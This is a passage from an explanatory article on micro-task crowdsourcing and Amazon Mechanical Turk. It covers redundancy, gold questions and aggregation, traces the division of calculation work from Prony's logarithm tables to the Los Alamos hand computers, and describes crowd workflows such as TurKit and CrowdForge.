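# Amazon Mechanical Turk and Micro-Task Crowdsourcing: Buying Human Judgement in Small Pieces

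## What micro-task crowdsourcing is

Micro-task crowdsourcing is a way of buying human judgement in small pieces. A company or researcher splits a job into questions that each take a person seconds or minutes, posts them on a website, pays the people who answer, and feeds the answers to a computer program. Each question is a micro-task that a person can do without seeing the rest of the job. Crowdsourcing is the wider term for giving work to a large, open group of people. It also includes projects like Wikipedia, where unpaid volunteers decide what to write. In micro-task crowdsourcing, the buyer sets the questions in advance and pays for each completed task.

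Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, was the best-known marketplace for this work. It closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), but other companies still sell similar work. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Mechanical Turk, which Gadiraju, Demartini and colleagues described in *Human Beyond the Machine* (2015) as the micro-task platform that academics used most.

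Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera of Amazon explained in ACM Queue in 2006 which of the company's own jobs suited this approach. The jobs ran to millions of pieces, each needing little context, and software either could not do them or was prohibitively expensive. The amount of work also varied too much from day to day for Amazon to adjust its staff to match. Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues (2017) found similarly uneven demand in *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics*, a study of 27 million micro-tasks from a marketplace whose name they kept confidential. From January 2015 onwards, buyers there posted about 30,000 tasks on a median day and more than 900,000 on the busiest one.

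### Following one question through the loop

Suppose an online shop has merged two catalogues and now has 10,000 pairs of product listings that might be duplicates. For each pair, a person must say whether both listings show the same product. Amazon's own engineers tried to write software to remove tens of thousands of duplicate product pages, gave up, and turned to people, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*. Wang, Kraska and colleagues (2012), in *CrowdER*, later ran nearly the same job on Mechanical Turk as an experiment, using listings from two shopping websites. Software removed pairs with few words in common, which cut 1,180,452 possible pairs to 8,315, and workers judged those that remained.

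One of the examples in that paper shows where simple software gets stuck. The first listing reads "iPhone 4th generation White 16GB" and the second "Apple iPhone 4 16GB White". They are the same phone. A program can score the resemblance by dividing the number of words the two names share by the number of different words in both names together. Here that gives 3/7, or 0.43. But "Apple iPhone 4 16GB White" and "iPhone 4 32GB White", which are different models, score 3/6, or 0.50. Any cut-off low enough to accept the true match also accepts the false one. (Software has improved a great deal since 2012, and a pair this easy would no longer need a person. Harder pairs raise the same difficulty.)

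The shop's program posts the question as a short web form that shows the names and prices of the two phones, with two buttons labelled "same product" and "different products". The shop is the *requester*, the person, company or program that posts tasks and pays for them. Mechanical Turk called each posted task a *Human Intelligence Task*, or *HIT*. The requester chose the payment, how many people should answer, and any test they had to pass first. It also had to deposit the money before posting, which, as Barr and Cabrera pointed out in ACM Queue, protected people from requesters who might take the answers and not pay.

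The people who do the tasks are called *workers*. On Mechanical Turk, they browsed a list of open HITs and accepted the ones they wanted. When a worker accepted a HIT, the platform created an *assignment* for that worker alone, so a HIT answered by five workers had five assignments. No worker account could answer the same HIT twice.

Asking several workers the same question independently is called *redundancy*. It guards against a single worker misreading a listing or clicking without looking, but it is expensive, since five answers for each of 10,000 pairs means paying for 50,000 assignments. Combining the five answers into one is called *aggregation*, and the simplest rule for doing so is a majority vote. If four workers press "same product" and one presses "different products", the program records a match. Barr and Cabrera recommended accepting an answer once three of five workers agreed,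 and treated the lack of a winner as a sign that the question was ambiguous. Five workers choosing between two buttons always produce a winner, so the closest sign of ambiguity is a three-to-two vote.

A majority can still be wrong, for instance when most workers are guessing. Requesters therefore mix in *gold questions*, whose answers they already know. In Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases*, a requester puts 20 photos into one HIT, five of them with known answers, and uses a worker's answers only if the worker gets at least four of those five right. The shop could do the same with 20 pairs of listings. On a two-button question, a worker who clicks at random gets four or five out of five right about 19% of the time, while a careful worker who is right on 90% of pairs fails about 8% of the time. Five gold questions therefore catch most guessers but also reject some honest workers. In a survey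 of 1,000 workers, Gadiraju and colleagues found people who followed the instructions and gave valid answers, yet failed a test question because they were tired, bored or inattentive.

Finally, the requester approves or rejects each assignment. Amazon's *FAQs* gave requesters 30 days to do this. Approval released the payment, and a worker whose assignment was rejected got nothing. The program then marks the two iPhone listings as duplicates and deletes one. In practice, it posts thousands of pairs at once, and hundreds of workers answer them in parallel.

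### The name

In 1769 the Hungarian nobleman Wolfgang von Kempelen built what looked like a chess-playing machine, with a life-sized wooden figure in a robe and turban seated behind a cabinet. He would open the cabinet's doors to show sceptics the gears, but a chess master hidden inside chose the moves. The Turk, as people called it, toured Europe and beat many opponents, including Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon Bonaparte.

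Amazon's service was built the same way. A programmer sent a request and got back a result, as if from another computer, without seeing the people who did the work. Amazon's launch notice called this "Artificial Artificial Intelligence" (Amazon, 2005). Jeff Bezos, then the company's chief executive, explained the phrase to *The New York Times* in 2007, in an interview that Pew Research Center's *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* quotes. Normally a person asks a computer to do something, but here the computer calls on a person to do a task that is easy for people and very hard for computers. The software seems intelligent from the outside because people supply the intelligence.

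IEEE Spectrum pointed out that Mechanical Turk identified its workers by number instead of name, and argued that this design made their labour invisible, as the original Turk's cabinet had hidden the chess player inside.

### What people buy

Matching product listings is one of many jobs. The table lists the common ones, ordered roughly from questions of fact to questions of opinion.

| Kind of work | A typical question | What the buyer can check the answer against |
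|---|---|---|
| Matching records | Do these two listings show the same product? | The products' specifications |
| Transcription | What items are on this receipt? | The receipt |
| Labelling images | Is there a dog in this picture? | The picture |
| Moderating content | Does this photo break the site's rules? | The rules, where they are explicit |
| Rating search results | How useful is this page to someone who searched for "knee pain"? | Written guidelines, which leave room for disagreement |
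| Comparing AI outputs | Which of these two chatbot answers is better? | The facts, for errors of fact; nothing, for tone |
| Answering surveys | How satisfied are you with your bank? | Nothing, since the worker is the only authority |

A *preference rating* is a judgement of which of two or more AI outputs is better. AI developers use these ratings to train and test large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn from text how to write and answer questions.

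The share of each kind of task people bought depended on the marketplace and the method of counting. In December 2015, Pew Research Center found that 37% of the groups of HITs on offer on Mechanical Turk involved copying information from an image, often a sales receipt, and another 26% were for transcribing audio or video. Jain and colleagues counted single tasks instead of groups, on a marketplace they didn't name, and found a more even spread: 17% concerned the meaning or grammar of language and 13% were transcription. They also sorted tasks by what the worker did. A third involved filtering, which means answering a yes-or-no question or putting an item into a class, as in the question about the two iPhones, and 13% involved giving a rating.

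### Questions of fact and questions of taste

The top and bottom rows of the table differ in how many answers can be correct, which affects what a buyer does afterwards. "Is this the same phone?" has a right answer, even if the workers don't find it, while "Which colour for this shirt do you like?" has no single right answer. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (Jin and Zhu, 2018) defines a question as objective if exactly one option is correct, purely subjective if every option is correct, and partly subjective if more than one but not all are correct. Judging whether a web page is relevant to a search is partly subjective, since even expert judges disagree about it.

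Hard questions and subjective questions look alike in a buyer's data because workers disagree on both. Jin and Zhu separated the two by looking at who disagreed with whom. They took two sets of crowd answers, one from a product-matching task almost identical to the shop's and one from a task that asked whether a picture contained a "fashion related item". They calculated how often each pair of workers gave the same answer to the same question, then placed similar workers next to each other. In the fashion task the workers fell into three groups, each with its own habits of answering, but no such groups appeared in product matching. Since most workers on both tasks were reliable, Jin and Zhu inferred that the fashion groups had different ideas of what counts as fashion. This inference rests on a pattern in two datasets, and a group of workers who had all misread the instructions in the same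 way might look much the same. Still, groups like these are what one would expect from differences in taste, since mistakes tend to be scattered across workers.

Quality therefore means something different in each case. For the 10,000 pairs, it means the share of right answers, which the shop can estimate with gold questions. A majority vote makes sense there, because workers who disagree with a correct majority have made a mistake. A question of taste has no such share to estimate. The buyer can instead ask whether each worker read the question and answered honestly, and whether the workers resemble the people whose opinion the buyer wants. If 60 out of 100 workers prefer one chatbot answer and 40 prefer the other, recording only the majority's choice loses the split in opinion. Amazon's guide for requesters gave both reasons for collecting several answers: to check quality, and to identify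 biases in answers to subjective questions.

Disagreement between workers is often the only measure of error buyers have, but it is ambiguous. Jain and colleagues had no correct answers for their 27 million tasks, so they measured how often pairs of workers answered the same question differently, and took a high rate as a sign that the task was badly designed or hard. That is reasonable for transcription, but in a survey a high rate may only mean that people differ.

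Even the shop's question has a checkable answer only once the shop has defined "the same product". A 16GB phone and a 32GB phone are the same product to a shop that keeps one page per model and lets customers pick the storage, but they are different products to a warehouse. If the instructions don't specify which definition to use, careful workers will disagree, and asking more workers won't resolve the disagreement.

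### Quality, cost and reliability

A buyer of micro-tasks has three problems, and solving one often makes another worse.

Quality means whether the answers are good enough to use, in whichever of the two senses applies. It depends on the workers, but also on how the requester splits the job, words the question and combines the answers.

The requester pays workers for their answers, including repeated answers to the same question, and pays the marketplace a fee. The requester's own time adds to the cost. Wang and colleagues paid $38.10 to have three workers check each of their batches, which together covered 8,315 pairs. That looks very cheap, but it excludes the researchers' work designing the task. Delay also matters. When they admitted only workers who had first judged three test pairs correctly, the results improved, but the job took 19.9 hours instead of 4.5.

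Reliability means that the buyer can depend on the results without redoing the work. The loop depends on the five assignments coming from five people who each looked at the listings and decided independently. If one person runs all five accounts, or if five people paste the question into the same language model, the shop gets five matching answers but learns little more than it would from one.

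## Dividing mental work, from logarithm tables to Los Alamos and Amazon

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations by hand or with a desk calculator. Astronomers, navigators and later weapons designers employed these *human computers* because they needed more arithmetic than they could do themselves. Whoever managed the group had to split a problem into pieces, write steps that other people could follow, and find the mistakes in the results. Requesters on Mechanical Turk had to do the same, with far less contact with the workers.

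### Prony's logarithm factory

In 1793 the French government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony for new mathematical tables. France was adopting the metric system, which divided a right angle into 100 degrees instead of 90, so the existing trigonometric tables were useless. The government also wanted the logarithms of every whole number up to 200,000. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which made them indispensable before calculating machines. Prony did not expect to live long enough to finish the job by the known methods. In a speech of 1824, translated as *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he recalled opening Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, at the chapter on pin-making. Smith argued that workers who each did one step of the job made far more pins than workers who each made whole ones. Prony decided to divide the work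 of calculating logarithms in the same way.

His method needed no multiplication once it was under way. The English mathematician Charles Babbage, in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), explained it with a table of square numbers:

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
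| 5 | 25 | 11 | 2 |

Each first difference is the gap between one square and the next, and it grows by 2 every time. Someone who has only the top row can therefore continue the table by adding. The next first difference is 3 + 2 = 5 and the next square is 1 + 3 = 4. The row after that has a first difference of 5 + 2 = 7 and a square of 4 + 5 = 9.

With logarithms, no column of differences stays exactly constant. But if one keeps taking differences of differences, the last column changes so slowly over a short stretch that treating it as constant causes little error. Prony's main table of logarithms had five columns of differences, and each sheet of 100 lines started from newly calculated values.

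De Prony split the work among three groups. Four or five leading mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, looked for the formulas that many people could most easily work through at the same time, and did almost none of the arithmetic. Seven or eight calculators who knew mathematics well then turned the formulas into numbers and wrote the top line of each sheet. The third group, who only had to be able to add, subtract and write legibly, filled in the other 99 lines. De Prony estimated that at most 1% of the numbers in the finished tables came from formulas. The third group produced the rest, with each person doing 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day.

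To catch errors, two teams did the same calculations separately and compared the results. The second group also had ways to verify a sheet without redoing it. The layout allows at least one such check, because the result after a hundred additions should match, within rounding, the number the second group had independently calculated for the top of the next sheet. Mistakes tend to grow down the sheet, which makes them easier to see. If a worker continuing the table of squares writes 6 instead of 5 in the first-difference column, the next square is wrong by 1, the one after it by 2, and by the bottom of a 100-line sheet the error is close to 100.

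Most accounts of the project overstate its size. Prony said in 1824 that the third group had at least 70 or 80 members, and by 1832 his figure had grown to between 150 and 200. Lorraine Daston, in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2018), repeats the 1824 figure and dates the start of the work to 1791. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, compared these claims with salary lists and the names in the manuscripts. He concluded that the work began in 1793 and that there were probably never more than 20 or 25 computers. His rough calculation supports this. The tables held about 400,000 main values, each calculated twice, so 16 people each producing 100 correct values a day could have finished them in 500 working days.

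Roegel also points out that the scheme was less like a pin factory than Prony thought. In Smith's factory one person drew the wire, another cut it and another sharpened it, whereas everyone in Prony's third group did the same thing to different numbers. Matching 10,000 pairs of product listings is similar work, since every worker answers the same question about a different pair and nobody has to wait for anyone else. Although the operations were simple, Roegel found that Prony's instructions left a great deal unspecified, which Prony probably realised too late.

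The full tables never reached print. The French paper currency collapsed, the printer stopped work, and the government gave up on the project in the 1830s. One episode still shows how cheap the method had made arithmetic. When a minister asked for a shorter, portable version, Prony had his teams calculate it again, twice over, in nine days, because he expected that copying it out of the big tables would take months and introduce new errors. (They may have copied the starting values, according to Roegel.)

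### What Babbage concluded

Babbage concluded from Prony's scheme and his own visits to factories that dividing a job lets an employer buy only the skill each step requires. In the pin-making he analysed, ten people spent a total of about seven and a half hours on a pound of pins, at a labour cost of about 13 pence. Their wages ranged from 4½ pence to 6 shillings (72 pence) a day. If the best-paid man had done every step himself, just as quickly, the labour would have cost about 46 pence. Dividing a calculation saves money in the same way, because the employer doesn't have to pay a mathematician to do the addition.

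Babbage also concluded that a machine could replace Prony's third group. Prony had noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers of "the most limited intelligence", and Babbage wrote that people who knew only addition and subtraction usually calculated more correctly than those who knew more. If understanding the work did not help, a machine could do it. Babbage designed one, the Difference Engine, in which each column of differences would drive the next, but he completed only a portion of it. The evidence for his premise was weak, since neither man gave a count of errors, and Prony was recalling events of thirty years earlier in a speech in which he also inflated the number of his workers.

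Daston argues that histories of computing have focused on the wrong group and should look at the seven or eight people in the middle, who broke a difficult formula down into thousands of additions and subtractions in an order that others could follow. She calls this skill "analytical intelligence". She finds that demand for it rose when offices began to use calculating machines, and her best evidence comes from an almanac.

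### The Nautical Almanac

Nevil Maskelyne, the British Astronomer Royal, began publishing the *Nautical Almanac* in 1767 to help sailors work out their position at sea. Its tables cut the time needed to calculate longitude from four hours to about 30 minutes, according to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards*. Maskelyne recruited people around Britain, known as computers, to calculate the tables at home. He sent them written rules and printed forms, which set out the order of the steps and showed which of fourteen books of tables to consult at each one.

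One computer calculated a whole month of the moon's positions, far more than a micro-task. A second person, the *anti-computer*, calculated the same month separately, and a *comparer* checked the two sets against each other. Maskelyne employed two computers for the first half of each year and two for the second, and one of them, John Edwards, received £6 5s for each month's tables. A majority vote among five workers can select an answer, but a mismatch between two answers shows only that at least one is wrong. The comparer therefore had to be skilled enough to find and correct the mistake. *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes the comparers as also overseeing the computers.

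By the early 1930s the work had moved into an office, and its superintendent, Leslie Comrie, was introducing calculating machines. Comrie told the Admiralty that he used to ask W. F. Doaken, who had a master's degree, to "Do the Moon Transit", and would receive finished copy for the printer four or five months later. Now he had to divide that job among six or seven people and write 100 to 120 sets of instructions for them. This preparation took up 20% to 30% of the whole calculation. The new arrangement was still at least a fifth cheaper, Daston reports, partly because the office could hire young women at low wages. But two of the women, who converted coordinates on a machine, each needed three months of private lessons from Comrie. A buyer who compares only the wages of the people doing the small steps leaves out the costs of preparation and training.

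### The Mathematical Tables Project

In 1938 the Works Progress Administration, an American agency that created jobs during the Great Depression, set up the Mathematical Tables Project in New York. Because the agency wanted to employ as many people as possible, the project began with pencils and paper instead of machines, and many of its workers had little schooling. The physicist Arnold Lowan ran the project, and the mathematician Gertrude Blanch planned the calculations and wrote the worksheets.

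David Alan Grier describes the system in his history *When Computers Were Human* (2005). Blanch's worksheets reduced a function to a series of simple calculations, and the workers sat in groups according to the operation they performed. The largest group only added, another subtracted, a third multiplied by a single digit, and a few people did long division. Positive numbers were in black and negative ones in red. The adding group could add two numbers of the same colour and keep that colour, but if the colours differed, they handed the sheet to the subtraction group. This let people who had never learned the rules for negative numbers apply them correctly.

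The staff checked finished tables by taking differences, which uses Prony's method in reverse. Suppose someone writes 17 instead of 16 in the table of squares. The second differences are then 2, 3, 0, 3 instead of 2, 2, 2, 2, so a checker can see where the mistake is without recalculating any squares. At its largest the project employed about 450 people, and its tables had a reputation for accuracy.

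### The hand computers of Los Alamos

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico designed the first atomic bombs for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime weapons programme. Its physicists needed to know how much uranium or plutonium a bomb required and how neutrons would spread through it. They could not solve the equations with a formula, and they had too little of either metal to find out by experiment, so they approximated the answers with long chains of arithmetic. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) reconstructs how this arithmetic was done and who did it. Much of its evidence about the human computers comes from interviews recorded decades later, because most earlier histories said little about them and focused on the machines.

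Two physicists, Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson, bought electromechanical desk calculators and assembled a computing group in the spring of 1943. It began with about a dozen volunteers, many of them married to scientists at the laboratory. It had about 20 members by the end of the summer and 25 at its peak, which made it the largest group in the laboratory's theoretical division. Eventually about half of the human computers came from the Women's Army Corps, and they worked alongside the civilians for lower pay.

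Mary Frankel, who had degrees in psychology and mathematics and was married to Stanley, was the group's first supervisor. When a scientist brought in a problem, such as a set of measurements to analyse, she broke it into simpler parts and wrote out the steps on a special form. She also specified how many decimal places each calculation needed, since too few would spoil the result and too many would waste time. Five or six computers then sat at tables with their calculators for a four-hour shift, working on different parts of the problem at the same time, and the group combined their results. Most problems took from part of a day to a few days.

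The calculators were so loud that people found it hard to concentrate, and in summer the dust from passing trucks blew in through the open windows and wore out the mechanisms. To guard against the resulting errors, the group ran its more important calculations twice, and Frankel or another supervisor checked the results at intermediate points. An intermediate check catches a mistake before the next person uses it as a starting number.

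Later that summer the mathematician Donald Flanders took charge. He standardized on one fast make of calculator, partly to simplify repairs, though Mary Frankel and a colleague, Betty Inglis, insisted on keeping the machines they preferred. He also designed forms with columns that sped up the work. By late 1943 the group was still struggling to produce timely results for one bomb design, whose awkward shape complicated the arithmetic, and the laboratory had no housing for many more human computers. So it ordered punched-card machines from IBM, which read numbers from holes in cards, performed an operation and punched the result into a card.

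By March 1944 the physicists had written a procedure for the IBM machines and wanted to test it, but the machines had still not arrived. So Stanley Frankel, Nelson and Richard Feynman tried it out on the hand-computing group. As in Smith's pin factory, each person took over one operation. One only added, another only multiplied, and each wrote the result on an index card and passed it to the next person. Any missing step in the procedure would have stopped the work. The group worked as fast as the physicists expected the IBM machines to.

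The machines came soon afterwards, and in April Feynman staged a race. The people and the machines were nearly level for two days, then the machines pulled ahead because the people could not keep up the pace. So on each single operation, a person at a desk calculator was about as fast as the IBM equipment of 1944. The machines' advantage was that they did not tire, and the laboratory ran them around the clock, six days a week. Employers elsewhere had already found that people could not sustain such work for long. In 1929 the efficiency-minded head of accounting at a French railway wrote that the operators who punched its cards could manage no more than six and a half hours a day, according to Daston. She argues that repetitive calculation tires people in a particular way because they can never let their attention wander, whereas on an assembly line they might.

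The human computers still had work to do after the race. The machines were mainly used to simulate an implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. They did the calculating while the simulated shock wave passed through a single material. When it reached the boundary between two materials, the arithmetic became too complicated for the machines, so the operators handed the problem to the human computers, who worked it through and handed it back. Fifty-seven years later, Amazon applied to patent a computer system that passed its hard steps to people.

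Each person's step was simple, but many of the early volunteers were skilled, with degrees in mathematics or science. Kay Manley had studied mathematics and English, Josephine Powers had been a computer at the Department of Agriculture, and Margaret Johnson had a mathematics degree and had started graduate school. The chemist Joseph Hirschfelder ran training courses for those who knew less mathematics. Mary Frankel urged her staff to study in their spare time and told the most promising to make a career of computing.

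Knowing the purpose of the job may also have mattered. The soldiers who operated the IBM machines took three months to solve their first implosion problem. Feynman thought they were slow partly because nobody had told them what it was for, and he got permission to tell them. They then began inventing improvements, including coloured cards that let them run two or three problems through the machines at once, and the time per problem fell to about three weeks. It's hard to say how much Feynman's explanation contributed. Lewis gives the coloured cards much of the credit, and the operators were also gaining experience and later received better machines. Nobody gave the hand-computing group the same explanation.

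### From electronic computers back to people

Electronic computers made most of this work obsolete, fulfilling Babbage's prediction more than a century after he made it. ENIAC, completed at the end of 1945, could do in 30 seconds a calculation that took a person 20 hours. Los Alamos kept its hand-computing group until the mid-1950s. Many of the women there and elsewhere became programmers and operators of the new machines.

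Arithmetic proved unusually easy to hand over to machines, but the software of 2000 could not look at a photograph and say what was in it, as small children can. That year NASA launched Clickworkers, a website where volunteers marked the craters in pictures of Mars. Several people marked each picture, and software combined their clicks into one estimate of each crater's position.

In 2003 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish of Carnegie Mellon University turned a similar task into entertainment. Their ESP Game paired strangers at random and showed both the same picture. The players could not communicate. Each typed words describing the picture, and they scored when they had both typed the same word. Since they shared only the picture, a matching word was likely to describe it, and the program stored that word as a label. Once a word was established for a picture, the game banned it so that later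 pairs had to find others. In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), von Ahn and Dabbish reported that 13,630 people had produced almost 1.3 million labels in four months.

The rules of the game therefore provided redundancy, as well as some protection against cheating, because players did not choose their partners. But somebody had to make the task fun. Few people would play a game about whether two product listings show the same phone, so a company that needs that judgement has to pay for it.

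### Amazon's patents and the launch

Amazon, with its duplicate product pages, was such a company. In 2001 it applied for a patent, *Hybrid machine/human computing arrangement*, on a general way of using people for such jobs. In this design, a program breaks a task into subtasks that any person can do almost instantly without special training, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A central server sends the subtasks to people over the internet, collects their replies and returns one result to the program.

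Much of the application concerns how to choose people and how far to trust them. People register with the server and list their capabilities, such as the languages they speak, and the server records how often each person has been right. In one example, a program needs French speakers and asks for at least ten people per subtask, each with an accuracy of 90% or more. The server can then take the most popular answer, give more weight to people with better records, or keep asking until a set number of people agree. (A later section, "Combining several workers' answers", explains the statistics behind such rules.) Prony's two teams and Maskelyne's comparer served the same purpose, but in this design software compares the answers, and no expert decides who made the mistake.

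The application covers two ways of distributing the work. The server can send subtasks to people, for instance by email, or people can choose from a list on a website that shows what each subtask pays, as they did on Mechanical Turk. Several further applications from Amazon, all with a priority date of 16 November 2004, covered related parts of the business. Their titles refer to an electronic marketplace for "programmatically submitted tasks", the automatic checking of results, automatic pricing, and recommendations of tasks to workers.

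Amazon opened Mechanical Turk to the public in November 2005. In some of the first HITs, workers earned a few cents for picking the street photograph in a set that best showed a particular business. The marketplace was simpler than the system described in the patent applications, and largely left requesters to set prices and to check and combine answers.

Mechanical Turk lacked the shared room, training and supervisor that the human computers at Los Alamos had. A computer who didn't understand a step on one of Mary Frankel's forms could ask her, and if five people asked about the same step, Frankel would know that the form was at fault. A confused worker on Mechanical Turk could message the requester, but guessing or moving on to another HIT was quicker, and the requester could not easily tell bad instructions from careless work by looking at the answers alone. Maskelyne's computers had also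 worked alone at home, but he recruited them himself, gave them a month of calculation at a time and kept some of them for years. A HIT could take less than a minute, and the worker and requester knew nothing about each other.

What remained of the old arrangement was the writing of the steps, which Daston considers the skilled part. That job now belonged to the requester. Comrie, who was an expert in computation, still had to spend a fifth or more of the total effort on preparation. Anyone with a credit card could become a requester, and many had never written instructions for strangers before. ("Splitting a large job into small tasks and joining the results" describes the patterns that requesters and researchers have since worked out.)

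The work had also changed. Numbers in a mathematical table follow a law, so a checker can find an error by looking at the neighbouring values. Most judgements can't be checked against each other like this. Some of those about the 10,000 pairs of listings can, because if listing A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C, and a contrary answer means that at least one of the three answers is wrong. But if neither listing in a pair appears in any other pair, the shop has to rely on several people's answers about that pair alone.

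## Splitting a large job into small tasks and joining the results

*Decomposition* means splitting a job into smaller tasks whose results can be joined. A *workflow* is the order in which a requester gives out those tasks and passes on their results. Some jobs need little splitting, while others need several rounds in which workers write, edit and judge each other's work.

### Lists of independent items

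The shop's 10,000 pairs of listings are the easy case, because the job is already a list and no answer depends on another. The requester writes one form with blanks for the two listings. For each row of a spreadsheet, a program fills in the blanks, posts the form as a HIT, and writes the answers back into that row.

A job is suited to splitting if a worker can answer each item in seconds from what is on the screen, and somebody else can check the answer as quickly. It also helps to limit workers to a few fixed answers, since a program can count button presses but can't easily compare two paragraphs. A rough test of whether the items are independent is to imagine shuffling them. Workers can compare pairs of listings in any order, but a worker who gets one sentence from the middle of an essay may not know who "she" is.

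Some jobs can be split into small tasks after a little preparation. The transcription company CastingWords cut recordings into overlapping segments, so that a word cut off in one segment would be complete in the neighbouring one. Mechanical Turk workers transcribed the segments, other workers checked the transcripts, and software joined them.

Writing, planning and editing are harder to split because each part has to fit the others, and a program can't judge the quality of the result. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Programming with Human Computation*, Little (2011) addressed the quality problem by separating *creation tasks*, in which workers produce something new, from *decision tasks*, in which they compare or rate what others have produced. Votes and ratings are numbers, so the program can use them to choose the next step.

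### Improve and vote

*TurKit* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2009) presented a programming toolkit for jobs in which workers build on each other's answers. The program posts a text and asks one worker to improve it. It then shows the old and new versions to several other workers, who vote for the better one. The winning version goes to the next worker, and the loop continues until it reaches a limit the requester has set.

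Workers took turns deciphering a teacher's comment written in deliberately terrible handwriting. Each received 5 cents to make some progress, and put doubtful words in brackets. The first could read hardly any of the opening, and wrote "You (?) (?) (?) (work)". By the sixth version, this had become "You (misspelled) (several) (words). Please spellcheck your work next time." Four mistakes remained in the whole text, including "phoney" where the writer had put "flowery". Each deciphered word makes its neighbours easier to guess.

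A loop can be slow because it has to wait for workers at every step. In Little's experiments, the first answer to a one-cent HIT took four minutes on average. If the program crashed halfway through, simply restarting it would mean paying for the same answers again. TurKit therefore saves every answer in a database. When the program reaches a question that nobody has answered yet, it stops. Later it starts again from its first line, reading the saved answers instead of buying new ones. A requester can also look at the early results before writing the rest of the program.

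A drawback of showing workers earlier answers is that their own answers are no longer independent. *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) measured this by running iterative and parallel versions of three jobs. In the iterative version, each worker saw what earlier workers had done. In the parallel version, the same number of people worked alone, and the program chose or combined their answers.

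The first job was to describe a picture. For each of 30 pictures, six workers wrote or improved a description for 2 cents each, and workers chose the best in five rounds of five votes, at a cent a vote. The voting therefore cost 25 cents and the writing 12. Other workers rated the final iterative descriptions 7.9 out of 10 and the parallel ones 7.4. The iterative descriptions were also longer, and the gap in ratings disappeared once the researchers allowed for length. So iteration helped by adding detail, and there was no sign that it improved the writing in other ways.

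For inventing company names, however, the parallel version produced the best name for four of the six imaginary companies, although names from the iterative version had a slightly higher average rating (6.4 against 6.2). Workers who saw earlier suggestions tended to imitate them. For an online chat company, the first worker put "chat" into all five names, and so did the next two. Keeping workers apart therefore suits a buyer who needs one excellent name and can throw away the rest.

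The third job was to read 12 blurred passages. The iterative version got 65% of words right and the parallel version 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One iterative loop did badly on a passage that began "Please do not touch anything in this house". By the eighth worker, the text had become a polite invitation to ask for anything one needed. That reading made some sense, and the next eight workers barely changed it. The loop finished with 30% of the words right, although several people working alone had read the passage almost perfectly. Little and colleagues suggested running a few separate loops first and continuing only the best one.

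Showing each worker the previous worker's answer would be a mistake for the shop's 10,000 pairs, because a worker who sees that the last person pressed "same product" may just agree.

### Partition, map and reduce

Longer work needs a plan before anyone can share it out. In 2011 Aniket Kittur and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built CrowdForge, which borrowed its method from large computer systems that spread a calculation over many machines. In a *partition* task, a worker divides the job into parts. In *map* tasks, other workers each do a small task on one part. In a *reduce* task, a worker merges the results.

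To write an encyclopedia article about New York City, one worker drew up an outline with headings such as "Getting around" and "Attractions". Under each heading, several workers each contributed one fact and a link to its source. Another worker then turned the facts into a paragraph, and a program placed the paragraphs one after another. The requester did not need to know in advance how many sections there would be, because the program created the later HITs from the outline.

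The team made five articles this way, using an average of 36 HITs and $3.26 per article. It also paid eight workers $3.05 each to write the whole article alone. Other workers gave the group articles 4.01 out of 5 and the solo articles 3.75. The city's entry in the Simple English Wikipedia, which uses basic vocabulary, scored 3.95. The group articles did well for a few dollars each, but the sample was small. They were also much longer than the solo articles (658 words against 393), which may have raised their scores, as it did with the picture descriptions.

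The weak point was the outline, which a single worker wrote for each article. In one article, a bad outline damaged everything that followed. One remedy is to pay several workers for outlines and have another worker combine them. In a separate test, 20 workers wrote outlines for an article on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, and 20 others each merged three of those into one. Another group compared merged outlines with originals and chose the merged one 61% of the time.

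Sometimes splitting gets work done that nobody would accept whole. The team also wanted a table to help a suburban family choose a car. One worker listed criteria, such as safety, and another listed models. The program combined the two lists into a grid, and further workers collected facts for each cell and condensed that cell's facts into a sentence. The table took 54 HITs and cost $3.70. No worker would make a similar table alone, even for more than the whole group was paid.

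### Letting workers divide the job

In CrowdForge, the requester still decided to split the job into an outline, then facts, then paragraphs. Turkomatic, a research system from the same period, gave that decision to the workers as well. The requester described the job in ordinary language. A worker either did the job, if it seemed small enough, or split it into smaller tasks with instructions for other workers, who faced the same choice. Other workers then joined the results.

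Letting workers split the job spares the requester what Daston considers the skilled part of the work, but gives it to a stranger who may never have done it before. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023), a survey of this research, reports that workers wrote poor subtasks and unclear instructions, and that the errors spread to every later task. The process could also fall into an endless loop, for instance when a worker "split" a job by restating it. A requester can prevent much of this by watching the plan develop and correcting it, but then has to be at the screen while the job runs.

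### Find, fix and verify

Editing is difficult in a different way, because most of the text should stay as it is. In *Soylent* (2010), Bernstein, Little and colleagues described an add-on for Microsoft Word that sent a writer's paragraphs to Mechanical Turk for shortening or proofreading. They hired more than 8,800 workers while building it, and two kinds of worker behaviour caused the most trouble.

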